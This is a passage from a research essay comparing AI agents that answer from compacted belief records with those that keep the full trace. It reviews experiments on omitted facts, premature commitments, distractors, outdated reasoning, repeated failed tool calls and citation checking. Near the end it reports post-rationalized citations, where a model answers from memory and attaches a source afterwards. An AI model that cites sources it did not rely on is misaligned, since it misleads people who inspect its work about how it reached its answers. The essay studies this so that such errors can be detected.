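| 12 | 51% | 84% |

Real agents would often do better than this. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses from an incomplete state is right a quarter of the time, which raises the share of correct answers from 77% to 82%. Omissions may also cluster. An agent that misunderstands the question could miss all four facts in one run and none in most others, so fewer runs would go wrong overall.

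A gap check like SCOUT's helps too. If it led the agent to recover half of the omitted facts, the figure for four facts would rise from 77% to 86%. But the check works best for facts with an obvious place in the answer, such as the final cost of the bridge. It is less likely to catch the missing footnote, because the state looks complete without it.

### ABBEL: writing beliefs and hiding the history

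The ablation of SCOUT couldn't isolate the effect of hiding the trace. Lidayan and colleagues come closer with ABBEL. They ran the same models with the full history, with only a written belief state, and with both. Comparing the full-history runs with the combined runs shows the effect of writing beliefs, and comparing the combined runs with the belief-only runs shows the effect of hiding the history.

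They used five tasks, with 40 instances each: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, a game of guessing a city, and a customer service task in which the agent diagnoses a fault. The models had no special training. With beliefs alone, performance fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with the full history. In the tasks with a large drop, the agents that had only beliefs generally also did worse than those that had both. So most of the harm seems to come from hiding the history, since the models could write beliefs without much loss as long as they could still look back. (With 40 instances the standard error on a success rate can reach 8 points, so only the larger gaps mean much.)

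Lidayan and colleagues read the belief states to see what had gone wrong. Some left out information, some contained reasoning mistakes, such as the false assumption that a secret code can't repeat a character, and some included invented memories of earlier turns. These errors carried over into later belief states. Models often corrected themselves when a new observation contradicted the error, but by then they had wasted turns. An agent with the full history could work out the correct beliefs again from the original observations.

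Agents that had both their written beliefs and the full history went back to the history, and often rebuilt their beliefs from scratch. This made the history a useful safeguard, but an auditor would want to know that the agents didn't necessarily act on their written beliefs.

Training closed much of the gap between agents that keep only a record of their beliefs and agents that keep the full history. In a three-character code-breaking game, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a small model for belief states that matched the true set of possibilities. It then made 9.0 wrong guesses on average, compared with 9.7 for a model trained with the full history and 10.8 for one that kept beliefs but was trained without that reward. In a programming task where the agent has to question a user, the belief-keeping agent still did worse after similar training, passing 47.9% of tests compared with 51.9% for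 the full-history agent. In a task that involved answering 16 questions by searching a database, there was no significant gap between the two, and the belief-keeping agent's longest context was 13 times shorter. It seems that a model can learn to write nearly sufficient records for a particular kind of task, at least when the task takes no more than 20 steps, as in these experiments.

ABBEL probably overstates what SCOUT would lose, because ABBEL hides the history at every step, while SCOUT hides it only from the gap check and the final answer. But once a SCOUT agent has started its answer, it gets no new observations that could expose a mistake.

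### CompAct-Bench: twelve models write the record

The models in the ABBEL study are more than a year old. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent models on longer tasks. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks with files and tools. For each task, they took one successful run and stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of the twelve models then compacted the history to about 10% of its length. A fixed agent continued from the same point with the original instructions and the compacted text, and could take only as many further actions as the original run had taken. Each compacted text got three attempts.

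The continuations succeeded 56.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.0% for the weakest model to 68.5% for Claude Opus 5, which wrote the most useful records.

The missing 43 points should not all be attributed to lost information. More than nine in ten failed continuations ran out of actions, and the limit came from a run already known to have succeeded. A fresh attempt with the full history might sometimes exceed that limit too. Chen and colleagues cite the three successes out of three as evidence that the agent is reliable, but those successes don't show how often it would finish within the tighter limit.

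The results by type of task are more informative, because the limit worked the same way for all of them:

| Point at which the run stopped | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with the compacted text | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search, with no record at all | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Software, with the compacted text | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Software, with no record at all | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

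Search became harder the later the run stopped, while software repair became easier. Chen and colleagues attribute this to where progress is stored. A programming agent has changed files by then, and the files survive compaction. A search agent's progress exists only in its history: which candidates it has found, which it has ruled out, and what it still has to check. The compacted text added 26 or 27 points for search agents at every stage, but the amount they could lose kept growing.

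*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar divide within programming sessions. Agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but rules that existed only in the context could be lost permanently. In real sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

State-only answering resembles the late search case, since everything the agent has learned has to pass through the record. It is harder in one way, because SCOUT's final call can't search again. It is easier in other ways, because SCOUT has no 10% limit, writes entries as it goes, and can see the question. The models in CompAct-Bench apparently compacted the history without the task instructions, which the software passed on separately. In one search, the agent had guessed that a town in the question was a gold-rush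 town and added that phrase to its queries. All twelve models recorded the guess as if it were part of the question.

### Six ways for a record to go wrong

To find out what the compacted texts had lost, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to list everything an agent would need from each history to continue, about 28 items per task. The model then checked each compacted text against the list, and the researchers reviewed a sample of its judgments. The texts preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%.

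That is far below the 95% in the worked example. If a task needed four particular items and each survived independently with probability 0.69, all four would survive 23% of the time. The actual success rate is much higher, partly because many of the items weren't essential and the agents could look things up again.

Chen and colleagues sorted the harmful losses into six types. The examples below are invented. The last two columns give the share of failed continuations whose compacted text contained each error. "Stopped early" covers every failure in which the agent still had actions left, usually because it had submitted a wrong answer.

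| Error | Meaning | Example from the footbridge run | Stopped early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact is missing | No mention of the final cost | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | "The budget was £640,000." | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | An open guess appears as a settled fact | "Denholm Ltd repaired the bridge." | 56.7% | 46.0% |
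| Lost resolution | A settled question is missing or open again | "Either Denholm or Orrin won the contract." | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Progress or state loss | The record misstates what the agent has done or still has to do | "The minutes are still unread." | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target or rule has changed | "The payments database needs no approval." | 25.4% | 24.3% |

These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how much each error raises the risk of failing. The percentages for early stops are all multiples of 1/67, so that group probably contained only 67 cases, and a ten-point difference between the last two columns could be due to chance.

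Premature commitment matters most for an epistemic state, because an entry is by definition something the agent considers established. In one task, the agent had to name the girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the stopping point, a search turned up Emmanuel College in Australia, which was formed by such a merger in 1991. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and in the original run the agent kept looking until it found Veritas College in South Africa.

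Several of the compacting models recorded this half-match as a finding. GLM 5.3 Flash put it under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that received its text submitted the wrong girls' school after two actions. Four other models recorded doubts about the match, but the agents mostly settled for another school that didn't fit. Only about one attempt in six succeeded. SCOUT's anchors wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because an entry for Emmanuel College could have pointed to a genuine web page that confirmed the merger.

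The opposite mistake, leaving a settled question open, also does harm. In another task, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue, but it had eight authors where the question required seven, so the agent had moved on. All twelve compacted texts included the author count. Three treated the article as ruled out, and one listed the mismatch without suggesting another check. With each of these four, the agent reached the right answer, in as few as four actions. The other eight left the matter open, and in five of those cases the agent used all 39 of its actions, largely on the rejected article and related work. Chen and colleagues chose these cases because they were clear, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. They do show that counting the facts in a record can't establish that it is sufficient, since all twelve texts had the author count but differed in whether they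 treated the question as closed.

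## How material in the trace distorts the answer

An agent that answers from a short record may lose a footnote or a doubt along the way. In exchange, it should be better protected from contamination, which is a change in the answer caused by trace material that is irrelevant, outdated or wrong. Such material can affect the answer in at least four ways. Here is how each might look in the footbridge run:

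- Irrelevant text competes for the model's attention. The 2019 cutting also covers a flood and a school fair, and the model overlooks the footnote in the completion report.
- An earlier conclusion overrides newer evidence. The model has written "Probably Denholm" and answers "Denholm Ltd", although the minutes name Orrin & Sons.
- The model's own mistakes invite more mistakes. A badly formed query to the payments database fails, and the model sends the same query again.
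- The style of earlier reasoning changes how much checking follows. The notes so far are brisk, so the model writes "£8,000 under budget" without asking what the budget covered.

Hiding the trace from the final call should help with all four, unless the agent has already copied the problem into its state.

### Irrelevant text

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting material to 11 benchmarks. They gave seven models each question alone, then with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Every model did worse with distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 48.0 with a hard negative.

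Lee and colleagues' headline figure is a drop of up to 80% in average score, but it depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The 80% comes from a model with 8 billion parameters whose score on one tool-use benchmark fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell by 45%, from about 48 to 27.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of distractor. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no distractor, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a hard negative, a passage written to resemble the question. An agent's trace contains many passages that are related to the question but don't answer it, because a search for a bridge returns passages about that bridge. The larger drop is therefore probably the better guide to how a trace affects accuracy, although hard negatives may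 be more confusing than most real search results.

Lee and colleagues also tried three methods that use a language model to clean up the context, but none helped much. The noise affected the cleanup too, and the methods sometimes removed information the task needed. An agent that writes its state while reading a noisy trace faces the same difficulty.

Even obviously irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare in front of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. With the passages, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 24,200 tokens per problem to about 11,900, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. When the reasoning mentioned Shakespeare at all, it described the passage as irrelevant. In Qwen3-32B, which was analyzed on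 easier problems, most of the reduction in reasoning length came after the first candidate answer, where the model would normally double-check.

Shorter reasoning might itself lead to less checking, so Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed. They took nearly finished reasoning traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again with different amounts of Shakespeare in front of the trace. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the 16,000 tokens, the word "Wait", a common start to a self-check, also appeared half as often.

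A prompt that demanded maximum effort didn't solve this: gpt-oss-120b still cut its reasoning by half when the Shakespeare passage was in its context. Removing the passage seems more promising. In another test, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written with the passage in its context and added a line at the end telling it to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B reached 71.8% with the passage removed and 68.3% with it left in. For Qwen3.5-27B, the gap was less than a point. These differences are small for 400 problems, but they favour removing irrelevant material from the final call.

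### An earlier conclusion against newer evidence

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested what happens when a model's earlier reasoning supports one answer and the evidence in front of it supports another. They used questions from MuSiQue and from HotpotQA, a similar benchmark, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They took the paragraphs that support the correct answer and replaced that answer throughout with a false one of the same type. In one example, the edited passage gives the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. They kept a pair of versions only if a separate model found the original answer in one and the false answer in the other. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.
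2. The model under test reasoned over each version, which produced two reasoning traces. Li and colleagues kept the pair only if each trace stated the answer from its own version and not the other answer.
3. The model then answered the question with every combination of evidence and trace.

| | Trace from the original version | Trace from the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| **Original evidence** | Both support the true answer | Evidence supports the true answer, trace the false one |
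| **Edited evidence** | Evidence supports the false answer, trace the true one | Both support the false answer |

When trace and evidence disagree, the answer shows which of them the model followed.

Li and colleagues generated the answers in two ways. In *continuation*, the software gives the model the question and the evidence, inserts the stored trace as if the model had just finished thinking, and has it answer at once. In a *separate call*, the software sends a new request, with thinking switched off, that contains the question, then the trace as ordinary text, then the evidence. Both methods use the same trace and evidence.

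On HotpotQA, when the trace conflicted with the current evidence, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of cases if it continued the trace and 78.0% if it answered in a separate call. It repeated the trace's outdated conclusion in 69.4% and 15.9% of cases, respectively. When the trace and evidence agreed, accuracy was almost the same, at 96.2% with a separate call and 96.7% with continuation.

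Two things that differ between these arrangements are where the trace sits and which input comes last. To separate them, Li and colleagues also ran the separate call with the evidence first and the trace last. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the answer followed the current evidence:

| Model and benchmark | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last |
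|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6 | 37.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1 | 28.8 | 60.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8 | 41.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5 | 22.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7 | 13.5 | 40.7 |

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, the order of the inputs accounts for 60% to 91% of the gap between continuation and the separate call. For gpt-oss-20b, it accounts for only 13% on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue. The rest of that model's gap comes from moving the trace out of the thinking block and changing the instruction, two changes that Li and colleagues made at once.

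The formula for trace-based answering, P(y | q, H), doesn't distinguish between these arrangements, yet their results differ by as much as 60 points. A designer worried about outdated conclusions could therefore get much of the benefit of state-only answering by rearranging the input, without hiding anything from the model. A fair test of state-only answering should compare it with a well-arranged trace as well as with continuation.

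Li and colleagues also tried two corrections on Qwen3-14B with the HotpotQA pairs. In the first, the model still continued from the old trace, but was told to check the reasoning against the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of conflicts, slightly less often than without the instruction. In the second, the model reasoned from scratch over the current evidence, with the old trace labelled as notes that might be outdated or wrong. It then followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning.

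The first correction was unlikely to work, though, because the software inserted the finished trace after the instruction and the model then answered in about nine tokens on average, which left no room for a check. The result shows that an instruction to verify is useless if the model can't act on it. A model that could think after reading the same instruction might well do better. Reasoning afresh gives the model roughly that opportunity, but uses about twice as many tokens.

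Irrelevant text makes a model less likely to abandon an old conclusion when the evidence contradicts it. When Li and colleagues added the benchmarks' distractor paragraphs to the evidence, the share of conflicts in which gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in a separate call on MuSiQue fell from 62.1% to 41.3%. Qwen3-14B's share fell from 40.7% to 25.3%.

The models in the table are small by current standards. Within the Qwen3 family, greater size helped only a little. On the same HotpotQA pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence under continuation 8.7% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model 21.4%. The one much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered only by separate call and followed the evidence in 58.4% of conflicts.

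Its results also show a problem with edited evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the evidence 77.9% of the time when the evidence was genuine and the trace was false, but only 38.9% of the time when the evidence was edited and the trace was true. In the second case the model may know the right answer from training, and it seems wrong to count that as contamination. This can't explain the gap between continuation and the separate call, which the three smaller models show in both directions. It does mean, though, that the raw percentages probably overstate how often a model would keep an old conclusion despite a genuine correction.

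*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, which it calls belief inertia, in agents acting in text-based households. An agent can hold on to its expectation about the result of an action even after an observation contradicts it. In one example, the agent sees a knife on the table and then reasons that it still needs to find one.

They collected 100 such cases and, at three points in each, added a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact to the history. They measured the model's belief by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Before the action, the model leaned neither way. After the action but before the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. Seeing the result shifted its belief only slightly, and on average it still leaned towards the wrong answer.

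Since Wang and colleagues picked cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, this doesn't show how common the problem is. In their second test, which is more informative, they appended a description of the true situation to the history. The model's belief became correct and it completed more of these tasks, even though the observation it had ignored already contained the crucial fact. As in the experiments on input order, the model had the information but used it poorly.

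In their remedy, which resembles a short record, the agent predicts the outcome of its action at each step, compares the prediction with the observation, and updates a written belief state that replaces the full history. Adding this to the usual loop of reasoning and acting raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.7 to 3.1 points across three benchmarks, and small trained models often gained 10 points or more. The agent also does more explicit reasoning at each step, so some of the gain may come from that instead of from dropping the history.

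### Mistakes that invite more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of past errors with a simple task. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't count against a correct addition later.

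They then replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduces accuracy. Larger models were just as prone to this pattern of error, but models that think before answering weren't affected by it. This form of contamination may therefore matter less for current agents, most of which think first.

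Failed tool calls provide a second example. The usual agent loop adds the failed call and the error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether it does. Write C for the context before the attempt, a for the failed action, o for the error message, and π for the model's probability of writing an action. The corrective gain is

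$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

G is positive if seeing the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the action. It was negative in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). When the choice was restricted to four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. This still produced 83% of the original effect. The models were mostly copying a string in their context, regardless of what the message next to it meant.

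The remedies Gumaan tested have direct consequences for what a record should contain:

- Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce repetition.
- Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the same context that had led to the mistake.
- Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, and exact repeats stopped when the model always chose its most probable token.

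A record that leaves out failures can lead an agent to repeat them. For the footbridge, the most useful note would be something like "The payments database has no invoices from Orrin & Sons", without the wording of the query. This risk matters most for designs such as ABBEL, which hide the history throughout the run. SCOUT keeps the trace available for choosing actions, and no actions follow its final call. Gumaan tested only very small models, so it is unknown whether large ones behave the same way.

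A record of past errors can also help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. We would expect this gap if agents reused a strategy that had worked, but some error types may just be easier to recover from, so the comparison doesn't prove that the earlier experience helped.

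When material enters the context also seems to matter. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stored lessons from past failures outside the agent's context and retrieved the relevant ones only after detecting a new failure. Showing the agent the whole collection lowered its performance, because lessons misled it when the failure they described hadn't occurred.

### The style of earlier reasoning

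The form of a model's earlier reasoning can affect what it writes next, even if the facts stay the same. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) had six models start multi-stage planning tasks, such as choosing vaccination sites under cost and risk limits. Partway through, GPT 5.6 Sol rewrote each model's reasoning more concisely, with instructions to keep every relevant fact, doubt and intended action. In one example, it cut 152 words to 41. Each model then continued three times from the original history and three times from the rewritten one, with the same tool calls, results and instructions in both.

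Later reasoning was shorter with the rewritten history in 151 of 172 comparable pairs, and the median reduction was 32%. Nobody had told the models to be brief. They gave 165 correct final answers out of 174 with the original histories and 166 with the rewritten ones.

Rewording alone doesn't seem to cause the shortening. In a separate test, paraphrases of about the same length changed later reasoning by a median of 0.7%. But they lowered the number of correct answers from 68 to 59 out of 69, so even a rewrite of similar length can damage something the model needs.

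In a coding case study, Hristov looked at how much models checked a program before submitting it. The original and rewritten histories contained the same finished program and public test results. After seeing the runs, Hristov defined extended checking as at least 350 tokens of reasoning on the turn when the model submits. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in 11 of 18 successful runs with its original history and in none of the 18 with the rewritten history. Its median reasoning on that turn fell from 489 tokens to 12.

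The selected coding runs can't show whether the rewriting removed noise or useful doubt, because Hristov counted only successful runs. In almost all of them, the model submitted the existing program unchanged, so the extra checking had nothing to correct. Checking is valuable when the program is wrong, and the comparison leaves out those runs.

The planning tasks are better evidence because the models could fail them, and the concise histories did no visible harm on those tasks. But Hristov had already removed nine histories whose rewrites failed an accuracy review. If rewriting ever loses an important doubt, it most likely did so in those nine. GPT 5.6 Sol both wrote and reviewed the rewrites, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Two of Hristov's relatives also checked 12 accepted passages. One found no problems, while the other reported two and was unsure about a third.

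Hristov then compared normal and continuously compacted reasoning on 50 software repairs, using four models. For each model, the number of repairs solved differed by at most three between the two conditions. This rules out a very large drop in performance, but a loss of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed with only 50 tasks. Hristov lists the loss of "important doubts" among the possible explanations for the shorter reasoning. A more decisive experiment would plant an error in the finished program and compare how often the model catches it with the normal history and with the compacted one.

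Rodionov and colleagues found that a long irrelevant passage reduces checking, and Hristov found that a concise reasoning history can reduce it too. An epistemic state removes the long passage but is itself very concise, so it might also reduce checking. The effect might not carry over, since Hristov's rewrites replaced the model's own thinking and a state normally arrives as ordinary input. The effect is worth measuring before designers assume that a cleaner context makes a model more careful.

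### What the trace contributes

A trace can mislead a model when it conflicts with the evidence, but it helps the rest of the time. In the crossed experiment, removing a trace that agreed with the evidence lowered the three models' scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points. With distractor paragraphs present, removing it lowered scores by 11 to 23 points on HotpotQA and 35 to 46 on MuSiQue. The loss was similar whether the model answered by continuation or in a separate call, so a model can benefit from its earlier reasoning without having to follow it.

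To find out which part of the trace helps, Li and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models all the documents plus different versions of the trace. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Supplied with the documents | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Final line of the trace only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
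| Trace without its final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| Summary of the supporting facts | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| No trace | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

The final line of the trace, which usually states the conclusion, helps nearly as much as the whole trace. But the 14-billion-parameter model also gets about two thirds of the benefit from the other lines without the conclusion, so it can apparently use either the conclusion or the steps that lead to it. The smaller model depends much more on having the conclusion stated.

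The summary is the closest thing in this experiment to an epistemic state. It contains sentences that support the correct answer, cut to the length of the model's own trace, and it does about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue. This is encouraging for short records of facts, but Li and colleagues chose the sentences using the benchmarks' own annotations, so the result shows how well a summary can work when its facts are selected perfectly. The model also still had the documents, and the traces were much shorter than a real agent's (68 tokens on average for Qwen3-14B in the conflict tests).

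A wrong conclusion in the trace often makes the answer wrong, as we would expect if most of the trace's value is in its conclusion. Li and colleagues took questions that four Qwen3 models had answered correctly and replaced the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Although the models still had all the documents in context, between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, and in 27% to 42% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. A premature commitment in an epistemic state, such as "Denholm Ltd repaired the bridge", could carry over into the answer in the same way.

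The timing of the clean-up also matters. With all paragraphs available throughout, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. Removing the distractor paragraphs only at the answering stage raised this to 39.5%, while removing them before the model reasoned raised it to 47.0%. The late removal achieved little more than a third of the gain from the early one because the distractors had already affected the reasoning.

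SCOUT hides the trace when the agent answers but not when it writes its entries, and its ablation couldn't show how much either step contributes. These results suggest that the quality of the entries matters more than hiding the trace at the end. They also favour entries that record facts rather than conclusions, since a model reading several facts might notice that they conflict. In the experiment with the inserted titles, the models could see the original paragraphs and still went wrong about half the time. A model answering from the state alone would have only the other entries to check a wrong one against.

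## What a link to a source proves

An entry's anchor is supposed to let people catch errors, so that a wrong entry does less harm. If the council's agent had written "Denholm Ltd repaired the bridge (Minutes, March 2021, item 6)", anyone who opened the minutes would find Orrin & Sons instead. But a successful lookup can show less than it seems to, because people take an anchor to mean at least three different things.

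### Existence, support and influence

Suppose the footbridge state has another entry: "The bridge reopened in June 2022. (Completion report, 2022, page 3)". The anchor could mean any of the following:

- **Existence:** the report has a page 3.
- **Support:** the content of page 3 establishes that the bridge reopened in June 2022.
- **Influence:** reading page 3 led the model to write the entry.

A cited page can exist without supporting the entry. Page 3 might contain only a plan to reopen the bridge in June, drawn up before a delay. Even if page 3 confirms the date, it may not have influenced the entry. The model might have remembered the date from a newspaper in its training data, written the entry, and then attached a page that seemed to match. The inspector would see the same entry and page whether or not the model had relied on the page.

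In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the model also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and finding a source afterwards. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026) applies the same conditions to an agent for sustainable finance.

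An inspector who only wants to know when the bridge reopened just needs to check that the source supports the date. Whether the source influenced the answer matters for finding out how the agent reached it. Influence also affects how far to trust unchecked entries. If the model writes from memory and adds citations afterwards, ten good citations are weak evidence about an eleventh entry, where its memory may be out of date.

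Testing whether a source influenced an answer takes an experiment. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and has the model answer again. If the model reports the false value, it used the passages, and if it reports the original, it relied on memory. *ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes a source and checks whether the answer or its citations change. Removal can miss influence when two documents both give June 2022, because removing either one may change nothing. Editing every copy of the date avoids that problem but doesn't show which document the model used.

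The trace allows an easier check. If the log shows that the agent never opened page 3 before writing the entry, page 3 can't have influenced it. Opening the page doesn't prove that the entry came from it, since a model can open a page and still write from memory. Even this check needs the stored trace as well as the state.

### How often citations hold up

Links to sources that don't exist are the easiest citation errors to measure and fix. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten older models and research agents had cited, and found that between 5% and 18% didn't work. They looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that measure, the models had invented 3% to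 13% of their addresses. Rao and colleagues call this a lower bound, but the archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed.

GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% when it had a tool for testing URLs. A state that points to lines in a stored file, as SCOUT's does, is even simpler to check, because ordinary software can confirm that those lines exist.

Cited pages fail to support claims much more often than links fail to work. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. The links from the 11 strongest models worked at least 94% of the time, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Letting models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, lowered the rate of support from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

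The scoring behind these figures may be somewhat harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. In addition, a language model made the judgments, after a manual review of 50 to 100 of them.

For designing an epistemic state, it is more useful to know where the mistakes start. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems in which several agents pass material to one another. They compared samples of each agent's output with the material it had received, and counted unsupported claims and missing or incomplete citations. The table gives the percentage of sampled items with a mistake:

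| Type of text | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied word for word from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summary of one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summary of all the results of a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher's notes, based on the searcher's output | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because a copied snippet can fail only by losing its context, while a note can also be poorly cited. But 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's notes were claims that the researcher's inputs didn't support, so these alone affected more than half of the sampled sentences. MS-Agent's summaries suggest that paraphrasing one document is fairly safe and that combining several is riskier. AI-Q also used a small model to take notes, which may explain part of its high error rate.

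This favours recording one fact from one source in each entry and putting any combination of facts in a separate entry. Hirsch and colleagues tried something similar by replacing AI-Q's notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited. On 50 questions, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the gain is uncertain.

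They also traced unsupported statistics that agents had copied from one another word for word, along with a citation that had never supported them. Each agent that copied such a claim did its job correctly. An inspector who only compares the final answer with the state could miss this kind of error, because the answer may match a false entry.

The best evidence on whether a cited source influenced an answer is indirect. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman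 cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported 57% for a larger model, but they counted only cases where the original statement reappeared, so their figure isn't comparable.

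A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which source the model cites. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the right article and then cited the wrong one. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the source influenced the answer, either. The percentages are evidence that the problem exists rather than estimates of how common it is. SCOUT's agent writes most entries soon after reading a passage, before it has a final answer to justify, which should leave less room for post-rationalization, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

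### Entries that are hard to anchor

Some useful entries need more than one passage to support them. For example, "The repair finished £8,000 under budget" depends on both the minutes and the completion report. The inspector has to check that the list of premises is complete and that the conclusion follows from them. In the ContextCam run, the list for SCOUT's entry e7 was incomplete.

An entry can also record a search that found nothing, such as "The payments database has no invoices from Orrin & Sons". SCOUT defines an anchor as a region of the document, so this entry would have no region to link to. The anchor could instead point to the query and its empty result in the trace. A reader could then confirm existence and influence fairly easily, but support would be weak, because an empty result shows only that this query matched nothing. The council may have filed the invoices under "Orrin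 and Sons Ltd", for example.

An inspector needs the exact wording of the query to notice this. But a model that sees a failed query may repeat it, as Gumaan's small models did, so the entry should use the anchor to link to the wording instead of quoting it. Deleting the trace would then destroy the evidence for the entry.

Dropped qualifications are harder to detect. The £452,000 entry, for example, leaves out the footnote about the lighting. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* counts a statement as supported only if it must be true whenever the source's content is true. If "the repair" includes the lighting, the entry fails that standard, but a checker that sees only the line with the figure would still pass it. Copying the line word for word wouldn't help either, which is why Hirsch and colleagues test whether a snippet has lost context it needs.

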